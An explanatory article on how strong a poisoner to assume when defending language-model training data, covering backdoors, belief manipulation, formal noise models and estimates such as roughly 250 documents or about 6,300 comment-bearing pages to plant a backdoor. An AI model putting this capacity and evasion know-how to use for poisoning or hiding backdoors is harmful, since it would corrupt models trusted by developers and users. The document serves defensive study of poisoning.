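# How strong an attacker to assume when defending AI training data against poisoning

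## Data poisoning and what an attacker model specifies

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made the problem bigger because their developers train them on more text than anyone can read, most of it written by strangers.

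A developer defending such a model has to decide what to assume the poisoner can do. These assumptions, once written down, are called an attacker model (or "threat model"), and they determine which defenses make sense and how much they will cost.

### Where outsiders' data enters training

In its public notice on model training, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes two broad steps. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, a short chunk of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model with examples of good answers and people's ratings of its answers.

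In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a real pipeline in detail and publish the data and code behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After extracting the plain text, they removed pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of unsuitable length, repetitive or spammy pages, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, which removes exact copies, near copies and recurring passages, reduced the total to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality, and the developers sampled by topic and score, dropping weak pages and repeating the best ones up to seven times.

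These steps between the crawl and the training set make up the curation pipeline. An outsider's text enters at the crawl and has to get through all of them. The pipeline can also amplify the poison, because a poisoned page that the classifier rates highly may appear in the training set several times.

The resulting mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens, 76 percent of them from Common Crawl. Most of the rest came from academic PDFs and GitHub code. A shorter stage called midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering. More than a fifth of those tokens still came from Common Crawl.

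The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. This stage uses far fewer examples, and the developer often writes, buys or generates them, but outsiders can still supply some. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning at this stage, addresses the case of practitioners who download unverified datasets from public repositories such as Hugging Face. In preference training, the model then learns from comparisons or ratings of alternative answers, and some of those ratings can come from ordinary users. Olmo 3's training ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for good answers, many of which a program can check.

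The largest commercial models draw on the same kinds of sources. For GPT-6 Astra and its later releases, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, the company's own web crawl, private third-party datasets, vendor-made material, and conversations with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from users who have not opted out. The text alone exceeds 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, adds datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and chats that users allow the company to use. Neither company gives the share that each source contributes, so an outside analyst can identify the entry points but not how much data comes through each.

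### What a poisoner may want

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model wrote in English until the trigger appeared, then switched to German. The same technique can make a model comply with dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse.

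Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on particular inputs, and the attacker doesn't have to add anything to those inputs later. Vassilev and colleagues cite an incident at VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to make the service misclassify that family.

Belief manipulation is a form of targeted poisoning that aims to change what a model asserts or recommends on a topic, so anyone who asks about that topic is a potential victim. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted question-and-answer texts that favored one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, then measured whether the trained model gave higher probability to statements favoring the same company.

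Indiscriminate poisoning, called "availability poisoning" in the NIST taxonomy, lowers the model's overall quality. In early attacks of this kind on spam filters, the attacker sent spam stuffed with words common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking messages that people wanted.

Real attacks can fit more than one of these kinds. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) includes a denial-of-service attack that makes a model produce gibberish, as an indiscriminate attack might, but only when a prompt contains a trigger. The trigger makes it a backdoor, and users who never type it won't notice the attack. The paper also tests context extraction, where the trigger makes the model repeat confidential text from its instructions.

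All of these attacks work through the data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model poisoning" for attacks that tamper with the training code or the finished model instead. Those attacks require different defenses.

### The five parts of an attacker model

A usable attacker model states the poisoner's goal, budget, permitted changes, reach and knowledge.

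The attacker's goal determines what the defender must measure, and it can require more than access to training data. A backdoor is useless unless someone later gives the model an input containing the trigger, so the attacker also needs some control over inputs. The attacker usually wants to hide the attack too. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants a high success rate when the trigger is present and no change in the model's behavior otherwise.

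The poisoning budget is the most training examples the defender assumes the attacker controls. The defender can write it as a count, k, or as a fraction of the data, η. The two are interchangeable for a fixed dataset, but as a dataset grows, the same count becomes a smaller fraction. Souly and colleagues trained models of different sizes, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each. Those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, whose corpus was more than twenty times as big.

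Suppose a defender had instead fixed the budget at 0.1 percent, the share assumed in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. At the average length of the poisoned documents in those experiments, that is about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest. A bigger corpus doesn't enable a given attacker to write that many more documents. A fixed count therefore suits an attacker who can write only a limited number of pages, while a fraction suits one whose access grows with the dataset, such as a contractor who supplies one in every hundred examples.

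Fractions also depend on the unit. In a typical setup from *PoisonForge*, ten poisoned pairs are about 1 percent of the fine-tuning examples but 1.8 percent of the tokens, because the poisoned pairs are longer than average. Nor does a larger fraction imply more work for the attacker. Producing ten of a thousand fine-tuning examples takes less work than producing 250 web pages, even though the web pages are a negligible share of pretraining data, so a percentage from one training stage means very little when applied to another.

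The third part is what the attacker may change. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all the literature studies insertion and substitution, and hardly any of it studies deletion, though removing the right examples could also change a model's behavior. Where examples carry labels, the attacker model must specify whether the poisoner controls them. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that a human checker would accept. Such attacks are harder to spot but typically need more poisoned examples. In pretraining text, the next word serves as the label, so whoever writes the text also controls the labels.

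In preference training, an attacker can poison a model without writing the poisoned text. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker is a single ordinary user who can only type prompts and vote on the answers. The user prompts the model until it happens to produce the desired falsehood, then votes it up. This method planted invented facts and pushed generated code toward insecure practices for all users.

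Reach describes which training examples the attacker can affect. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who uses automated tools to post comments on other people's web pages, and who cannot know which pages a crawler will visit or which will survive curation. Only a random portion of this attacker's poison, if any, ends up in the training set. An insider at a data vendor, by contrast, might pick exactly which examples to replace. Formal theory has the same distinction between malicious noise, where the adversary may corrupt only randomly selected examples, and nasty noise, where the adversary selects the examples after seeing the whole dataset.

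An attacker model specifies what the attacker knows about both the data and the defense. Security researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, and gray-box attackers in between. Vassilev and colleagues justify the white-box assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case, not as a description of likely opponents. Partial knowledge can still be easy to get. The web commenter in Graf and colleagues' study has no access to the developer's systems but can run publicly released filtering tools on a draft before posting it. Ettinger and colleagues released their filtering tools, so anyone attacking a similar pipeline can test their attack against those tools first. Defenders would be unwise to count on the filters staying secret.

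A phrase like "an attacker with 1 percent of the data" leaves most of the attacker model unspecified. The attacker might only flip labels at random in that 1 percent, or might be an insider who knows the defense and chooses and rewrites the examples accordingly. A defense that handles the first attack may do nothing about the second.

### Two ways of being wrong

One mistake is to assume too strong an attacker. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can influence the model, gives some protection, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that it can lower accuracy. Other defenses split the data into separate parts, train a model on each, and combine their predictions by vote. Each model is then trained on less data, and every answer requires running many models. The guarantees such methods offer also hold only up to a certain number of poisoned examples. A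 defender who assumes the attacker can poison more than that accepts these drawbacks without a guarantee that covers the assumed attack.

He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that much of the research takes the attacker's access to the data for granted, even though developers keep many datasets private and clean them carefully. They add that later training stages can dilute poison planted in earlier ones. Real incidents give them some support. The cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and Google's Gmail spam filter, all involved systems that kept updating on new public input, which are much easier to poison than a curated corpus.

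But both arguments have weakened. The web-comment attack needs no privileged access. The dilution argument is weaker because every attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* survived post-training except the attempt to make the model comply with harmful requests.

The other mistake is to assume too weak an attacker, and it is harder to catch. Routine monitoring tends to detect indiscriminate poisoning because accuracy drops. A backdoored model can pass the same checks because the tests do not contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger does not help much either. In the language-switching experiments, the model kept writing English when given phrases that only resembled the trigger.

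Repair may then mean training again from scratch. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining and the stages directly after it took roughly 47 of those days. Excess caution is easier to notice than a missed backdoor, because it raises computing costs and lowers benchmark scores, while a backdoor may stay hidden until someone uses it.

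To decide how strong an attacker to assume, a defender can start with a formal noise model, then estimate how much poison could get in, how much would do harm, and when corrupted data may pass for random error. The defender can then weigh what a worst-case guarantee would sacrifice, set a poisoning budget and justify it in writing, and test whether that budget was set correctly.

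## Choosing a formal noise model: what each one costs in error and computation

A formal noise model expresses an attacker model mathematically by specifying what share of the training examples an adversary may corrupt and under what rules. Theorists can then prove the lowest error that any learning algorithm could achieve and how much computation is needed to reach it.

Nearly all of these models extend the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this framework, an unknown function c gives each input x one of two labels, such as spam or not spam. The function belongs to a known family, called the concept class. Inputs are drawn independently from a probability distribution D. An algorithm, called the learner, receives n labelled examples and returns a rule h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) for an input x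 drawn from D.

With clean data, the error can fall as close to zero as one likes if the class has a finite VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is 3.

### From careless labels to a hostile insider

In random classification noise, the mildest model, each label flips independently with the same probability η, which must be below one half. The closest human counterpart is a careless worker, such as one who labels a random tenth of the items by tossing a coin and so gets about 5 percent of all labels wrong.

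The best achievable error is still near zero, because this noise weakens every pattern equally. With labels written as +1 and −1, a flip rate of η multiplies the correlation between the label and any feature of the input by 1 − 2η, so a learner can recover the original correlation by dividing the measured one by that factor. The factor is 0.98 at η = 1 percent and falls to 0.2 at 40 percent, where the learner needs roughly 25 times as many examples for the same precision. The computer scientist Michael Kearns proved more generally that any class an algorithm can learn efficiently from averages over the data, called statistical queries, can also be learned efficiently under random classification noise.

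Massart noise lets the flip probability vary from input to input, up to a ceiling η below one half. Suppose a company sends each item to one worker picked at random from a pool, and an attacker has bribed 10 percent of the pool. Every item then has at most a 10 percent chance of a wrong label, and the attacker decides which topics to mislabel. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that honest annotators can also have uneven error rates. With unlimited computation, the error can again approach zero because the true label is still more likely than the wrong one on every input.

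Under Huber contamination, the attacker can fabricate whole examples. Each training example comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − η and from a distribution the attacker chooses with probability η. The web commenter whom Graf and colleagues studied fits this model well, because that attacker cannot see the finished dataset or delete what other people wrote.

In the malicious noise model, which Valiant proposed in 1985, each example has an independent probability η of falling under the adversary's control. The adversary can replace such an example with anything, and has seen every earlier example when choosing. People who fed abuse to Microsoft's Tay chatbot were in roughly this position, since they could watch its responses and adjust what they sent. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li also considered accidental causes, such as failing hardware.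 They argued that errors in real computing environments are too unpredictable for anyone to assume they follow a convenient pattern.

Under malicious noise, no learner that returns a fixed rule can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is 1.01 percent at η = 1 percent. To prove this, take two functions, f0 and f1, that differ only on one input, x\*, which f0 labels 0 and f1 labels 1. Let x\* have probability p under D. If f0 is the truth, clean examples of x\* with label 0 make up a share (1 − η)p of the data, and the adversary fills its share η with copies of x\* labeled 1. If f1 is the truth, the adversary does the reverse. When (1 − η)p = η, or p = η/(1 − η), both situations produce the same data, with the two labels equally common on x\*. Any fixed rule therefore mislabels x\* in one of the two situations, where its error is at least p.

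Among 10,000 examples at η = 1 percent, about 100 clean ones have x\* with its true label and 100 corrupted ones have it with the false label. More data does not help, because the proportions stay the same. Whichever label a fixed rule gives x\*, the rule is wrong in one of the two situations and has error p there. The adversary in this proof does not adapt to the data, so the limit also holds for Huber contamination.

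By the same limit, a learner can reach an error of ε only if the noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε), however many examples it receives. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the noise rate is Δ below this threshold, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, so halving Δ can quadruple the data required.

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) lets the adversary see the whole clean dataset and choose which examples to corrupt, instead of leaving that choice to chance. The adversary corrupts a share η of the examples on average. An employee of a data vendor who can edit the finished dataset has this power. The error limit for fixed rules rises to 2η, or 2 percent at η = 1 percent, because the adversary can now remove true evidence as well as add false evidence. Suppose x\* has probability 2η, so that about 200 of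 10,000 examples contain it. The adversary can relabel 100 of them and leave the labels evenly split.

That attack changes only labels, so an adversary who cannot alter inputs is just as damaging by this measure. An example is a labelling contractor who sees every item but cannot edit the text. This kind of adversary is studied in agnostic learning, where the learner cannot assume that any function in the class fits the data and has to do nearly as well as the best one. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) explains that the limit depends on what counts as an error. A rule that fits the received labels as well as possible may have an error of 2η against the true function but only about η against the corrupted labels. A defender who tests on held-out data from the same contractor would measure the smaller error.

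Randomized rules can beat these limits, because a rule that answers at random on x\* is right half the time in both situations. Blanc worked out the lowest error they can reach. The percentages below are for η = 1 percent, with unlimited data and computation.

| Noise model | What the adversary controls | Best error, fixed rule | Best error, randomized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | Nothing: labels flip at random | Near 0 | Near 0 |
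| Massart | Labels, with probability at most η on each input | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Huber, malicious | Whole examples, in a random share η | η/(1 − η), or 1.01% | Half of that, or 0.51% |
| Agnostic | Labels only, in a chosen share η | 2η, or 2% | η, or 1% |
| Nasty | Whole examples, in a chosen share η | 2η, or 2% | 1.5η, or 1.5% |

Under nasty noise, a randomized rule can get its error down to η if the learner knows the distribution of inputs. A trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs is enough for this, so a defender has a reason to keep some data from a source that no outsider can alter. The higher error limits for fixed rules also depend on one input appearing repeatedly. Blanc proved that a fixed rule can do about as well as a randomized one when no single input is very likely to appear. Varied, deduplicated text is probably closer to that case.

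### Poisoning aimed at one prediction

All of these errors are averages over inputs, but many attackers care about only one input. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the examples of a loan applicant who wants one application approved and a marketing campaign that wants a language model to speak well of one product. In their model, the adversary sees the clean training set and the test input, then replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples to make the learner get that input wrong. The learner does not know which input is the target.

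If some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is of order dη. To see where the d comes from, imagine d inputs with unrelated labels, each with probability just under η. Whichever input is the target, the adversary can replace every training example that shows it, so the learner has to guess its label. The d inputs together have a probability of about dη, and a guess is wrong half the time, so the error is about dη/2. An adversary without a target could replace the same number of examples, but that would be enough to remove only one of the d inputs from the training data.

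If no function in the class fits the data perfectly, the damage can be greater. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest achievable excess error, meaning error beyond that of the best function in the class, is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and η = 1 percent, and ignoring constants, dη is 10 percent and √(dη) is about 32 percent.

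The square root comes from a coin-tossing problem. The learner sees many tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts one more. A good learner must predict tails when the probability of heads is ½ − √η and heads when it is ½ + √η, so its prediction must change from tails to heads within a window 2√η wide. The adversary can shift the apparent bias by η. For some biases in that window, this shift changes the prediction with a probability of order √η, and an adversary who knows the final toss can always choose the harmful direction.

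Learners need randomness in this setting. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best function, which is close to 100 percent if the best function's error is just under 50 percent. A suitably designed randomized learner avoids this doubling, and Chornomaz and colleagues showed that seeing its random bits in advance does not help the attacker.

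Neither rate gives a meaningful guarantee for large models. At η = 0.00016 percent, the smallest poisoned share in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, dη exceeds 1 once the VC dimension d passes 625,000. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, and large language models have billions of them.

For k poisoned examples among n, the term dη in the formula equals dk/n. If a developer increases the data in proportion to the model's flexibility d, then d/n stays constant and dη depends only on k. This resembles the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found, but the resemblance may be a coincidence, because their experiments involved backdoors in transformers and the theorem concerns the worst case for two-label classifiers.

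### What efficient algorithms can reach

With unlimited computation, a learner can handle both malicious and nasty noise by searching the whole class for the function that agrees with the most training examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that this brute-force search reduces the error to order η. But the number of candidate functions usually grows exponentially with the number of input features. Theorists call an algorithm efficient only if its running time grows polynomially, and efficient algorithms may have much higher error than brute-force search.

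The standard test case is the halfspace, a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A simple spam filter that scores words works this way. Efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces to any desired accuracy from clean data and under random classification noise.

Under Massart noise, the known efficient algorithms reach an error of about η, measured against the noisy labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that this is nearly the best an efficient algorithm can guarantee, even when the adversary flips hardly any of the labels it could. The attacker who bribed 10 percent of the workers might use them on only a tiny fraction of the items. Brute force would then reach almost zero error, but no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of 10 percent.

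The proof assumes that Learning with Errors is hard. This problem is to detect a hidden linear pattern in numbers blurred by small random errors, and cryptographers build encryption systems on the belief that no fast algorithm can do it. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed how to convert this problem into noisy halfspace data, so an efficient learner that beat their bound would also solve Learning with Errors quickly.

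Agnostic learning is even harder. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, proved under a related assumption that no efficient algorithm can guarantee results noticeably better than guessing. This holds even if some halfspace fits all but a vanishing share of the labels, and even if the learner may return a rule that isn't a halfspace. Blanc's optimal learners do not avoid this problem. Most of them are efficient only with a subroutine that finds the best-fitting function in the class, which is itself a hard task for halfspaces.

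These results allow the inputs to follow any distribution, and restricting the distribution makes learning easier. If the inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, efficient algorithms can get within a constant factor of the best halfspace's error. But *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves, again assuming that Learning with Errors is hard, that an efficient algorithm's error must exceed the best halfspace's by an amount that shrinks only very slowly as the number of features grows.

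*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that withstands nasty noise when inputs are made of independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes. Its error guarantee is weak, however, because the proven bound is of order η raised to the power 1/25. Ignoring other constants, that is 83 percent at η = 1 percent, which is worse than guessing, and the bound beats a coin toss only if fewer than about 3 in 100 million examples are corrupt. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect that the power could improve, but for now the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

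Very low noise rates avoid the hardness results. If an efficient algorithm can learn from m clean examples, a method due to Kearns and Li, recounted by Blanc, Huang and colleagues, turns it into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m. At still lower rates no special method is needed, because a small random sample probably contains no poison. With a poisoned share of 0.00016 percent, a sample of 100,000 examples is clean about 85 percent of the time. That is enough data to train a spam filter but not a large language model. At the same rate, the 9.7 billion deduplicated documents behind Olmo 3 would include about 15,500 poisoned ones.

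### Outsiders, insiders and the power to choose examples

With unlimited computation, moving from malicious to nasty noise roughly doubles the unavoidable error of a fixed rule. Blanc, Huang and colleagues studied whether this gap widens when learners must be computationally efficient. They found that it depends on whether the learner must handle every input distribution or only a known one.

If a learner has to work for every distribution, malicious and nasty noise are nearly equivalent. An efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η can be converted into an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same rate, with error at most 1.01 × (ε(1 − η) + η). For η = 1 percent and a malicious-noise error of 1.01 percent, this bound is 2.02 percent, just above the 2η limit of 2 percent. The proof splits each nasty corruption into a deletion and an addition. Malicious noise already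 covers additions, and deleting examples amounts to changing the distribution of inputs. A learner that works for every distribution also works for the altered one.

The proof required a way to make learners more reliable under nasty noise, which was harder than expected. The usual method splits the data, trains a model on each part, and keeps the model that scores best on a held-out part. This can fail under nasty noise because the adversary sees all the parts together and can coordinate the corruptions, including those in the held-out part. Blanc, Huang and colleagues found a more careful procedure that works with modest overhead. Their counterexample to the usual method also matters in practice, because held-out data is not an independent check if the attacker can edit its source.

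Malicious and nasty noise are no longer equivalent when the learner needs to succeed on only one known distribution. Suppose one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, as nearly all of cryptography requires. Then for any number r, however large, there is a concept class and a noise rate η such that an efficient algorithm can learn the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient algorithm can reach even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. With r = 100, an insider who chooses which examples to corrupt can defeat every efficient learner for that class at a hundredth of the noise rate that an efficient learner can tolerate from an outsider.

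The construction hides a secret key in the labels. Some examples each reveal one bit of an error-correcting encoding of the key, and the labels of the rest look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can't choose which true examples to remove. Its best attack on a bit is to add an example that contradicts the true one, but the learner can spot the contradiction, treat the bit as missing and recover the key from the other bits. A nasty adversary can replace the true examples, which leaves no contradiction. The code uses only strings with few ones, so the adversary can make every key look alike by changing those ones to zeros.

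That learner succeeds by exploiting contradictions, which are pairs of examples with the same input but opposite labels. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners whose output stays the same when someone adds such a pair to the data. If one of these learners tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c below 1/2. The factor arises because a malicious adversary needs two added examples to imitate a swap, one to cancel a true example and another to put a false one in its place. Under the same cryptographic assumption, no better factor is possible.

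Blanc, Huang and colleagues describe the class behind the unlimited gap as artificial and leave open whether a natural one exists. As a rule of thumb, a defender might treat an insider who controls 1 percent of the examples like an outsider who controls 2 percent. No theorem guarantees this for neural networks. Their ordinary training does not strictly ignore contradictions, since a contradictory pair pulls the predicted probability toward one half.

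### How much it helps to hide the data

An insider can also see the data. An adversary is called adaptive if its corruptions can depend on the actual sample, and oblivious if it must choose them before the sample is drawn. The difference can matter a great deal when the algorithm is badly chosen. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that counts the ones in a long list of coin tosses and checks whether the total is a multiple of 100. An adaptive adversary can make the check succeed every time by altering at most 50 tosses, while an oblivious one can barely change how often it succeeds.

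Such procedures are rare in practice. The same paper proves that algorithms based on statistical queries behave about the same against both kinds of adversary. If the adversary can only add examples, any algorithm can get the same protection with polynomially more data. Huber contamination, malicious noise and the adaptive addition of examples are therefore equivalent up to that increase in data.

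Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to every type of corruption. The defense is to collect a much larger dataset than the algorithm needs and train on a small random subset. An adversary who tailored the corruptions to the full dataset cannot predict which examples will end up together in the subset. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private gives little more robustness than publishing it.

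The extra data required can be large. For the simplest kinds of corruption, the proven bound on the size of the larger dataset is of order n⁴/ε⁴, where n is the number of examples the algorithm uses and ε is the permitted difference in its behavior. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives quadrillions of examples. The true requirement may be much smaller, but at least one task needs roughly n² examples when an adaptive adversary can delete some of them. A developer who already trains on most of the usable web does not have that much extra data.

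The equivalence can also fail. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) studies learners that must reproduce a distribution rather than label inputs, which is closer to language model pretraining. It shows that some classes of distributions are learnable when an oblivious adversary adds examples but not when an adaptive one does. This separation requires infinitely many possible examples, so it does not carry over directly to text of limited length. The theory therefore does not settle how much secrecy helps in a single pretraining run, and a defender should not give secrecy much weight.

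### What carries over to a language model

The hardness results rule out an efficient algorithm that succeeds in the worst case, meaning for every function in a class and every permitted corruption. The hard cases come from cryptography and contain patterns that no fast procedure can detect. Nobody has shown that web text contains such patterns or that a poisoner could plant them in a useful way. Training a transformer by gradient descent is also just one algorithm applied to one dataset, and the model predicts the next token from many thousands of options instead of choosing between two labels. A defense for this setting may work well even though no efficient method works in general.

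The results do justify suspicion of sweeping promises. If a vendor claims that a fast method protects any model against any corruption of 1 percent of the data, and "protects" means near-optimal accuracy, the claim conflicts with well-supported assumptions in cryptography. The vendor must be relying on some further condition. Based on the theorems, the method might need inputs of a known type, a trustworthy sample, a much lower poisoning rate or an attacker who can change only labels. Each of these conditions describes the attacker or the data, so it belongs in the written attacker model, where someone can check it.

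A defender can also choose a different noise model for each data source. Huber or malicious noise suits a web crawl, and agnostic noise suits ratings from a contractor who can't edit the items. For a dataset that a vendor's staff could rewrite, nasty noise is the safer choice. It only raises the limit on unavoidable error for a fixed rule from about η to 2η, but the extra computation is harder to predict.

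### What an average error leaves out

A model can have a low average error and still contain a backdoor that works every time. The PAC framework weights errors by how often an input occurs under D, and Kearns and Li remark that a learner may in effect ignore very rare inputs because they add almost nothing to the total. That is reasonable when errors are accidents, but a poisoner can choose a trigger because it is rare.

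If η is the poisoned share of 0.00016 percent used earlier, the nasty-noise limit for a fixed rule, 2η, is 0.00032 percent, or about 3 errors per million inputs. If a backdoor works every time and its trigger appears in one of every 10 million ordinary requests, it adds 0.00001 percentage points to the average error, about one thirtieth of that limit. A learner could therefore match the best possible guarantee for a fixed rule and still produce the attacker's chosen output on every input that contains the trigger.

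A tester would expect to see the trigger once in about 10 million ordinary requests, but anyone who knows the trigger can put it in every request. Those requests do not follow the distribution D that the guarantee covers.

The theory of targeted poisoning closes only part of this gap, because its target is itself a random draw from D. The rate dη limits the probability that such a draw is vulnerable. This bound suits belief manipulation, where the victims ask ordinary questions, but not backdoors, where the attacker creates the vulnerable input by adding the trigger. Hanneke and colleagues accordingly class backdoors as a combination of poisoning and a test-time attack, which is outside their model. To rule out a backdoor, a defender needs a guarantee that covers triggered inputs, such as a certified budget for each output. Without such a guarantee, the defender has to find out by experiment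 how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor.

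## Estimating how much poison an attacker can get into the training data

An attacker's capacity is the number of poisoned documents they can get into the training set. Defenders have to compare it with the number a backdoor requires. They also have to estimate capacity separately for each channel, because a web comment, a Wikipedia edit and a labeling contract offer very different access.

On the open web, an attacker's capacity is roughly the number of places where they can put text multiplied by the inclusion probability, the chance that text put there ends up in the final training set. The attacker can increase the number of places with money and effort, but the inclusion probability depends mostly on crawlers and curation pipelines, which the attacker does not control.

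### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that a vast literature assumed an attacker could alter the training data, and they tested whether an outsider really could. They studied ten image datasets whose maintainers distribute a list of web links instead of the images, so anyone who wants the dataset has to download each image from its original address. Some of the domains in those links expire, and whoever buys one can serve a different image from the same link.

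In 2023, about $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each dataset, served no images, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

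They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. When they searched two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, they found only one, and its buyer was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

The $60 figure is now mainly of historical interest. The maintainers of six datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, short codes that no longer match if a file changes, so a downloader can reject a swapped image. Checking hashes also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. The attack also works only on datasets made of links, and Common Crawl stores the pages themselves.

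Carlini and colleagues also examined Wikipedia, which anyone can edit but whose editors usually revert vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is live when the snapshot process reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently. The process follows a predictable schedule, so attackers can time their edits to it. Using past edit records, and without editing anything, the researchers estimated that 6.5 percent of malicious edits timed this way would end up in a snapshot. Their estimates for 36 language editions ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent.

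If 6.5 percent of edits succeed, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into one English Wikipedia snapshot. Carlini and colleagues do not calculate that number, but they warn that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below their estimates. Thousands of bad edits within a day or so would be hard for Wikipedia's editors to miss.

### Comments on other people's pages

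Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in the dataset behind Olmo 3, according to Graf and colleagues, who looked at the rest of the web instead. Their method, called HalfLife, splits the inclusion probability into three parts:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured)

A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. One study estimated how common such pages are by scanning 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them.

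Injected text is captured if it survives extraction, the step in which software converts the page to plain text and discards menus and other clutter. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The poison survived extraction 71.9 percent of the time.

The last part is the chance that the page gets through curation. Graf and colleagues used the filters behind Olmo 3. Rules about features like length and repetition kept 28.8 percent of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of what remained, so 5.5 percent of the pages survived. Removing duplicates made no difference.

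Multiplying 3.4, 71.9 and 5.5 percent gives an inclusion probability of about 0.13 percent for one attempt on a randomly chosen page. The poisoned share of the training set also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes.

In their experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To get that many into the training set, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000. But a visitor can see whether a page has comments, so an attacker can try only pages that do. The 3.4 percent factor then no longer applies, the success rate rises to about 4 percent, and 250 documents take about 6,300 pages. Graf and colleagues do not give this lower figure, but it follows directly from their measurements.

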